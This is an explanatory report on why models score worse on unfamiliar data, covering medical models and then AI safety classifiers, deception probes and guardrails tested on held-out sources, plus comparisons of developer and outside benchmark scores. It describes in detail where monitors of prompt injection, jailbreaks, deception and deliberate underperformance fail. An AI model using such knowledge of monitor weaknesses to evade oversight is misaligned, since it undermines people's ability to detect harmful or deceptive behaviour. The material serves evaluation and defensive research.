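Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the data, combined with many features unrelated to the right answer, can be enough to make models with higher accuracy on familiar data less accurate on unfamiliar data. For a simple linear classifier, they proved a lower bound on the error at a new site under these conditions. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score could in that case be picking the worst one for a new site.

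### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Medical researchers have long tested models at outside hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained three pneumonia models, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept each patient's images in a single part of the split. They used no Indiana images for training.

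| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had by far the highest held-out score and the largest fall when tested elsewhere. Its AUC of 0.931 came largely from recognising which hospital an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. AUC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it. At those rates, about 73% of such pairs in the combined test match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia to an NIH image without it. A program that ranked images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, would get all of those pairs right. It would get about 2% of all pairs wrong and have to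 guess on the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a program.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but the marker wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

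The model trained on both hospitals scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its score in Indiana, 0.815, was higher than both. The whole drop from 0.931 to 0.815 could therefore have occurred because telling the hospitals apart no longer helped, even if the model detected pneumonia just as well. The developer of such a model could find most of this inflation without outside data by scoring each source separately.

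Zech and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with an experiment. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
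| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out and Indiana scores were almost the same when the rates were equal. With the most unequal rates, the held-out score rose by as much as 0.16, but the Indiana score did not rise. It may have fallen, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores have margins of error of about 0.09. For the same reason, little can be concluded from the modest drops of the two single-hospital models in Indiana.

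Even one hospital can contain several sources of data. A neural network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards on all 6,254 test images, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built for that hospital alone could still predict pneumonia partly by recognising the department. A model's performance can also drop on new data from the institution that supplied its original dataset. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for recognising COVID-19 on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset, covering a longer period, from the same institution.

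### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have tested one commercial model particularly often. Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on figures from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. The university's account, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, adds that only 12% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

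In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic called the researchers' set-up hypothetical, said that hospitals have to tune the model before use, and argued that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low for most doctors and nurses. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

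The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong but had answered a less useful question. A model can look accurate because its inputs already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. In a later study, described by the university in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

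The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's score substantially. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions under three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. If definitions mattered as much for the first version, this 0.09 difference would account for about half to two thirds of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The model was trained on the research definition but scored highest on the Medicare one, so the advantage of familiar labels was smaller here than the difference in difficulty between definitions.

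The model's performance also varies between hospitals when the definition stays the same. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, each with more than 33,000 patient stays, so chance explains little of the variation. This variation, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, is an example of the source effects in the theory of test gaps. According to the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. All nine results were below Epic's range, so an unlucky choice of outside hospitals probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

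### A second version, tuned at each hospital

Epic released the second version in 2022. It used a different type of model, addressed some of the criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The AUCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86.

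The agreement is good news for those hospitals, but it isn't evidence that the model works at places that supplied no training data, because all four hospital systems had first tuned it on their own records. The test therefore resembles the comparison in which Koh and colleagues added a slide from the new hospital. Wong and colleagues point out that they can't say how the model would perform without tuning.

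The first version did better in this study than in earlier ones, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four health systems. It was still worse than the second version at all of them, but its best result slightly exceeded Epic's original range. The scoring method accounts for some of the differences between studies. For their main figures, Wong and colleagues treated each visit as one case. When they scored each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the second version's AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore predictions from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

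Tuning didn't make the scores comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

### Epic's other models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

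| What the model predicts | AUC according to Epic | Average AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The gaps range from almost nothing to 0.15 or more, so subtracting a fixed amount from developers' figures would not correct them. Some of the larger gaps also arise partly from differences in the patients tested. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients, and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. Ranking patients who are all seriously ill is harder than separating them from healthy people. In the third study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or older, the AUC was 0.82. That leaves a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.13, and even the smaller gap may partly reflect a different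 mix of patients.

### Radiology and the regulators

A 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* compared internal and outside test results for 86 image-reading algorithms. On the outside data, 70 (81%) did at least slightly worse. Scores fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The review used published scores, so these losses include the effects of harder cases and different labels as well as inflated internal scores. Outside data can also be easier. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on noisy labels may score higher on an outside set for which a doctor has picked clear examples.

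For years, few studies tested their models on external data. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep learning studies published from 2015 to 2019, found that 77 (14%) did.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning. One principle is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should address every potential source of dependence, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a similar set of principles in January 2025.

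The held-out squares in the Dutch hospital dataset fail this standard because they come from the same patients as the training squares. Zech and colleagues' held-out X-rays come from different patients than the training X-rays but from the same hospitals, so they meet the standard for patients but not for sites. The principles are only guidance and set no minimum number of outside hospitals. The results for Epic's first sepsis model suggest that testing at one outside hospital is not enough.

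### From hospitals to general models

The size of these gaps probably doesn't generalise to frontier language models. Training data from three hospitals covers very little of the variation between hospitals. Frontier models are trained on text from an enormous number of sources, so few kinds of writing are as unfamiliar to them as the fifth hospital's slides were to the tumour model.

Broad early training does not fully prevent a model from losing accuracy at new places, though. The wildlife and X-ray networks were both trained on ImageNet's photographs first, and they still lost accuracy. ImageNet is tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about frontier models, but it does show that a model can learn shortcuts from a few narrow sources in the last stage of training despite its broader early training.

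The pneumonia model learned a shortcut because the hospital an X-ray came from predicted the diagnosis well. Ordinary training on internet text has no single label for a source to predict. Such labels appear later, when a developer trains a safety filter on harmful and harmless prompts, or trains a chatbot to refuse some requests and answer others. If a filter's harmful examples come mainly from one group of writers, it could likewise learn to recognize those writers' style instead of harmful content.

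The problems of definition apply to any model, however broad its training. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began, much as Meta and OpenAI differ on which prompts are unsafe.

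## Safety classifiers tested on sources left out of training

A chatbot's safety classifiers flag harmful requests, attempts to get the model to break its rules, and instructions hidden in emails or web pages that the model reads for a user. Some classifiers, often called guardrails, use the text. Others, called probes, use activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Probes can also flag deceptive answers, whose text may look harmless.

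Most probes are linear. Given a list of activations h, such a probe calculates

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w, one for each number in h, and the constant b. The probe flags a prompt if the result is above a threshold, usually 0.5. It adds almost no computation, because the language model computes the activations anyway. But activations also reflect a text's language, format and style, so a probe can learn to identify the source of its training examples, much as the pneumonia network identified hospitals.

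### Three tests of one probe

Fomin's collection contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets because they used the same task, getting a model to reveal a password. Of the resulting 17 sources, six contain only attacks, five contain only ordinary text, and six contain both. The main probe read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, where h has 4,096 numbers.

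| Test | Did the training data include the same source? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five random parts, each tested after training on the other four (cross-validation) | Yes | 0.996 |
| Official test splits of six datasets | Yes | 0.997 |
| Each source in turn, after training on the other 16 | No | 0.912 |

The first and third tests use the same prompts, so harder prompts cannot explain the 8.4-point drop. Scores on the official test splits did not predict the drop, even though other people had made those splits.

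It is more certain that the AUC fell than how far it fell. The third test scores each source with a different probe, then computes one AUC from all the scores together. A score of 0.3 may mean "probably an attack" from one probe and "probably harmless" from another, which lowers the combined AUC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Other details instead make the fall look too small. About 10.5% of the prompts are exact duplicates of benign prompts in another dataset, so some left-out prompts remained in the training data. Fomin also chose which layer to read partly by accuracy on left-out sources.

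Probes on three other language models showed the same pattern.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should probably be 16.9, the difference between the two AUCs. The cross-validation scores are nearly identical, so they would give a developer no reason to prefer one model to another. Results for single sources varied even more. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools when their source was left out of training, while the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

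### Missed attacks and false alarms

For the six datasets with official test splits, Fomin compared the Llama probe's accuracy on the split with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official split | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
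| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, which makes little difference for the large datasets. The deepset split has only 116 prompts, so its margin of error of about 7 points is larger than the gap between its two columns.

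On Mosscap, which contains only password attacks, the probe missed 5 of 1,000 attacks when it had trained on other Mosscap attacks and 206 when it had not. On Enron, which contains only office email, it wrongly flagged 8 of 1,000 emails when it had trained on other Enron emails and 174 when it had not.

Suppose a company's traffic consisted of 950 emails for every 50 attacks. If the official-split rates held, about 87% of the probe's alerts would be real attacks. If the left-out rates held, about 19% would be, and staff would have to look through 165 false alarms to find 40 attacks.

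### How the probe recognised its sources

Every Mosscap prompt begins with the same instruction to guard a password. If Mosscap is in the training data, a probe can classify every Mosscap prompt correctly by detecting this instruction, without learning to detect attacks.

Fomin tested how easily a classifier could tell the sources apart by training one to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time when trained on features from a sparse autoencoder, and 89.1% of the time when trained on the raw activations that the main probe used. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and each number ideally responds to one recognisable concept.

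Fomin then looked for the features that a probe relied on only because of a particular dataset. The test compares a feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after one dataset is removed:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) ÷ (weight of j with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out of training. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

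Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts responded about as often to benign prompts as to attacks. The other six responded much more often to attacks, so they looked like real signs of one. But one of these six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin removed the jayavibhav dataset. A developer who checked only whether a feature was more common in attacks would have kept it.

Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features carried the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that these 14 explain the loss. A second experiment gives better evidence for a link. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the source. Accuracy on left-out sources fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. The directions that identify a source therefore also carry information about harm, so a developer can't simply delete them.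 The effects on single datasets were large and inconsistent, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one set of attacks in emails and falling by 34.4 points on the attacks in tool output.

Six other remedies did little better. Training the probe so that a second network could not identify the source raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, with unstable results. Three ways of giving small datasets or rare kinds of attack more weight lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing harmful and harmless examples made no difference. Setting Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better versions may exist.

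Large gaps in accuracy occur in mixed datasets as well as in those that hold only attacks or only harmless text. Recognising the source of a mixed dataset doesn't reveal the label, but two of the three largest gaps are in the mixed datasets jayavibhav and qualifire. Fomin reports a gap of 12.5 points for five mixed datasets together. That figure may come from a different version of the probe, because adding a sixth dataset reportedly raises the gap to 41.1 points, while the accuracies in the main results allow no more than about 21. The large gaps on jayavibhav and qualifire are firmer evidence.

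### Deception probes on outside data

Researchers usually train deception probes on simple data. They instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, have it begin the same factual statement in both cases, and train the probe to recognise which instruction the model received. They hope the probe will then detect lies when nobody has told the model to lie.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a deception probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten outside datasets. The average AUC was 0.689, and the scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. They also trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the other 20%. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. But held-out splits usually inflate scores, so the difference of about 0.3 overstates how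 much a better general probe could gain.

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing. In that dataset, models face pressure to lie, for example while playing a company spokesperson. In one case the probe flagged a truthful answer that damaged the company, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it was reacting to the model's departure from its assigned role. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

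The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%, so collecting more facts would have helped little. Choosing the best instructions for each outside dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the instructions were chosen by their test scores. A single probe chosen on a small separate sample from three of the datasets reached 0.721.

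The drop in score on outside data depends heavily on how closely those data resemble the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and three of them scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out facts. The best score from any of the five was 0.992 on an outside set where, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions differ. The best score was 0.706 on an outside set of role-plays where the answers differ too.

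Two other kinds of probe also lost accuracy. The best probe for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, scored 0.976 at first and 0.879 when the subject changed to arithmetic. Scores for probes that detect high-stakes conversations fell by 0.20 to 0.28 when the data changed from invented single messages to real conversations.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would do better. They cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who scored 0.964 on the same role-plays with a 70-billion-parameter model. Size is unlikely to explain all of that difference. McKenzie and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that a high-stakes probe improved only from 0.887 to 0.916 when moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one.

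A probe that does badly on outside data may have lacked the right information in training or relied on the wrong features. Yoo and Skapars (2026) separated these explanations in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-plays and tested it on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about deliberately underperforming on tests.

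| Outside dataset | AUC after training on role-plays | AUC after training on the same dataset | AUC after training on role-plays with 7 to 14 selected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, first set | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Insider trading, second set | 0.874 | 0.950 | Little room for improvement |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.832 |

In the last column, the probe's weights were still learned only from role-plays, but Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the outside dataset to choose which directions in the activations the probe could use. This closed at least 86% of the gap on the two difficult datasets. The role-plays had contained nearly all the necessary information, but the ordinary probe had relied on the wrong parts of it.

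A developer doesn't have labelled examples from sources nobody has collected yet. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples for each direction and judge whether the direction represented deception in general or something specific to the role-plays. This raised the first score from 0.706 to 0.881 but the third only from 0.606 to 0.662.

### Guardrails on outside data

Guardrails that read text also do much worse on some outside data. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three downloadable guardrails on 13 public datasets. The guardrails' average accuracy was 58%, 68% and 69%. They wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless inputs and missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones.

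These averages are partly the result of testing guardrails on inputs they weren't built to detect. In Fomin's tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of direct requests for harmful content but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in other text. A detector from ProtectAI caught every password attack but none of the direct requests. A low average across many kinds of attack doesn't show that a developer exaggerated its guardrail's performance, unless it claimed the guardrail covered all of them.

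Some reported losses are small. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes a guardrail for models that process messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. It reports an AUC of 0.94 on the paper's own simulated test data, 0.91 on a set drawn from network-intrusion data and 0.89 on a set of altered transport messages. A loss of 3 to 5 points would be a good result, but these AUCs conflict with the paper's error rates. It gives false-alarm rates of at most 3.4% and miss rates of at most 4.2% on these datasets, which imply an AUC of at least 0.966 × 0.958, or 0.925. Two of the reported AUCs are lower than that, so at least some of the numbers are wrong. The deception probe that went from 1.000 to 0.992 is a more reliable example of a small loss.

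The developers who found test data in the training set of *Baszta*, their Polish classifier, compared three training recipes for it. The version that scored best on in-house data scored worst on outside data. The scores are macro F1, the measure also used for the wildlife cameras, averaged here over five categories of content.

| Recipe | In-house validation score | Score on outside prompts |
|---|---|---|
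| Standard | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
| Extra weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
| Averaging over all the words instead of using one summary position | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

The recipes' ranking on the in-house test reverses exactly on the outside test, but the evidence is weak. The in-house scores differ by less than 0.003. The outside test has 520 prompts, of which 505 concern crime and 4 are vulgar, and the 95% interval for the best outside score runs from 0.493 to 0.797. The developers had also used the outside test to choose the standard recipe, which gave that recipe an advantage on it. On four other outside datasets, the recipes differed by 0.4 to 5.1 points, and the reversal did not appear consistently. The result shows that differences in the third decimal place of an in-house score are no basis for choosing a classifier, but it doesn't prove that raising the score damages one.

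Much of the in-house task could be solved by vocabulary alone. The developers built a basic classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences, and it scored 0.868 in-house, close to the neural network's 0.911. Neither classifier did well on the outside prompts, where the vocabulary was different. With thresholds set on in-house data, the basic classifier scored 0.462 and the network 0.496.

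Some of this loss came from badly placed thresholds. For an earlier version of *Baszta*, the average probability assigned to prompts about self-harm fell from 0.81 on the in-house test to 0.27 on the outside test, where the AUC was still 0.94. The classifier ranked the prompts well but put most of the harmful ones below the usual threshold of 0.5. A developer can correct this with labelled examples from the new source, provided some of them are harmless. The outside test had no harmless examples, and the classifier flagged every safe text as criminal when its thresholds were set to get the best score on that test.

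### Different rules for the same label

A left-out dataset may also follow different labelling rules from the training data, just as Meta and OpenAI label unsafe prompts differently. The *Baszta* developers met this problem when they tested their classifier on BAN-PL, a set of posts from the Polish website Wykop.pl. Posts that moderators removed are labelled harmful and the rest neutral, though many of the neutral posts are full of profanity and insults. *Baszta* flagged 85.5% of the neutral posts, compared with 5.5% of the safe texts in its own validation data, because it had learned to detect offensive language, while BAN-PL's labels reflect what moderators chose to delete. A rival classifier, Sójka, trained on labels from Polish volunteers, flagged only 23.0% of the neutral posts and had a higher F1 score, so a classifier can separate the two groups better than *Baszta* did.

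Different labelling rules could explain some of Fomin's largest gaps, such as the 25.4 points on jayavibhav. The probe's high accuracy after training on the same dataset doesn't show whether they do, because the probe would have learned both the dataset's content and its labelling rules. To separate the two effects, someone would have to relabel the left-out prompts by the rules of the training data and score the probe again.

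However, disagreement over labels can't explain why the probe flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails when they were left out of training, because hardly any definition of an attack includes ordinary office email. The test labels also stayed the same when Yoo and Skapars restricted the directions the deception probe could use, so such disagreement can't explain its improvement from 0.706 to 0.929.

### Retraining on new traffic

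If a new kind of attack gets past a classifier, the company can add examples of it to the training data and retrain. The score on left-out sources then describes only the classifier as it was before the update. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this at the security company Sangfor. Staff confirm a new threat from about 30 examples, and AI agents then generate training data and retrain the guardrail classifier in 16 to 24 hours. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data.

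Ming and colleagues trained a classifier on six of these threats one after another and tested every version on all six. Each version's scores on the threats it hadn't yet trained on amount to a leave-one-source-out test in the order the threats appeared.

| New threat | F1 of the original guardrail | F1 just before training on the threat | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
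| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training the guardrail on threats Sangfor had already found raised its score on later ones by only 3 to 11 points. Training it on each later threat then added another 11 to 74 points. Its average score on six general public benchmarks rose by only 1.5 points over the whole period.

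The scores after retraining are also somewhat inflated, because Sangfor's traffic supplied both the examples that guided the training data and the test prompts. To check this, Ming and colleagues used methods published by other researchers to build test sets for three of the attacks. The final guardrail scored 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 on these sets, compared with 96.2, 97.9 and 97.0 on the corresponding sets from Sangfor's traffic. The differences of 1 to 5 points are much smaller than the gains from retraining.

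Retraining also depends on someone seeing the failures. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft note that privacy rules and contracts often forbid staff, and sometimes other models, to read customers' prompts. They tried using a second model to predict whether a guardrail's decisions were correct. Given ten labelled examples from other datasets, GPT-5.4 was right about 84% of the weakest guardrail's decisions on left-out datasets, compared with 58% if every decision was assumed to be correct. The improvement was 9 to 14 points for the other two guardrails. When the second model could see only scrambled fingerprints of the prompts, which protect privacy better, the change ranged from −0.5 to 3.1 points. A company may therefore have no good way of knowing that the guardrail on its most private traffic needs retraining.

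### What a left-out dataset cannot imitate

Two of Fomin's sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, are similar because they consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, but 44.6% when both were left out. Much of the first score therefore came from the similar dataset still in training. In contrast, accuracy on one set of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when related datasets were removed too. Still, an attack unlike anything in the public collections could be harder to catch than an ordinary leave-one-source-out test suggests.

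*Baszta*'s outside test was less closely tied to its training data. The test prompts came from an older public set of harmful requests, and the developers wrote artificial training prompts in the same commanding style. They confirmed that no test prompt had been copied into the training data, but the classifier was still trained on imitations. If a separate group had supplied the test prompts and kept them private, the developers could not have imitated their style.

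The same researcher prepares all the sources in a leave-one-source-out test, deciding which datasets to include, how to turn them into prompts and how to map their labels to "malicious" and "benign". A separate team would make different choices. The language model underneath a probe may also have been trained on the public datasets, even if the probe was not.

Fomin warns that the test overestimates performance in use if the datasets share methods, and may underestimate it if the left-out dataset is more unusual than real traffic. The test also doesn't measure how well the classifier resists people who adapt their attacks, because the prompts in a public dataset were written before the classifier existed. An outside team can try an attack, see whether the classifier catches it, and change the next one.

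## Developers' scores compared with those of outside evaluators

Outsiders can retrain a small safety classifier without one of its data sources, but they can't do this with a frontier model because the developer keeps the training data private and a single training run is extremely expensive. They have to test the finished model instead. The closest comparison with the developer's scores comes from rerunning the developer's own questions, and the loosest from using different questions, tools and graders.

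### The same questions again

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of frontier models, checked eight developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. It compared one model from each developer with its own runs. Two of the eight results were:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Epoch AI's standard error | Smallest significant difference |
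|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

Maverick had the largest difference in the developer's favour. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

The check could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a difference of up to about 4 to 6 points would not have counted as significant. An exaggeration would have to be about 6 to 9 points for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard errors also seem to include random variation from the choice of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, which affects both scores equally. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would detect smaller differences, but developers rarely publish their models' answers.

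Mistral had not reported a GPQA score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used one from another tester. For the other seven models, the developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven were higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to developers about 6% of the time. If developers have an advantage, it is only about a point, and better settings could easily explain it.

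This is good evidence that these developers reported their GPQA results honestly. It says nothing about leaks, which would raise both scores equally.

The close agreement is more impressive because GPQA scores change so easily. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's analysis of four popular testing programs, which use different prompts and amounts of randomness in the model's answers. One model's score varied from 74% to 80% depending on these settings. For downloadable models, the choice of hosting company mattered even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others, because some hosts cut answers short or passed on the settings incorrectly. A low outside score for a downloadable model may therefore be due to the host.

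### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside evaluator concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, newly written math problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the model solved closer to 10% in Epoch AI's own test, published on April 18, 2025.

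OpenAI's score may have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. If the newer set contained all 180 older problems, a model that solved 46 of those and none of the 110 others would score about 16% on the newer set. The change of questions could therefore explain more than half of the gap, but only in the extreme case where every added problem was too hard for o3.

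The model had changed too. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and BusinessGhana quoted Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that it got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing per problem. Results on a different test suggest how much the extra computing can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs contests of abstract puzzles, found that the prerelease o3 solved 76% of one set of puzzles with limited computing and 88% without the limit. Removing the limit thus multiplied the odds of success by 2.3. The same factor would raise a score of 10% on FrontierMath to about 20%.

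These two changes are enough to explain the gap, though they don't rule out inflation from shared or leaked questions. Comparing the two scores couldn't have revealed such inflation, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in both sets, and any advantage from having seen them would have raised Epoch AI's score as well.

### Problems that OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath had already become controversial. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. According to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5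 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that other developers usually see only twelve public samples.

Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath problems and solutions from OpenAI to allow an independent check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original collection had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier levels, and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. OpenAI has the questions for all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but lacks the solutions to 53 of them. It has never received 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4.

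| Model | Level | Solved, of those with solutions known to OpenAI | Solved, of those with solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
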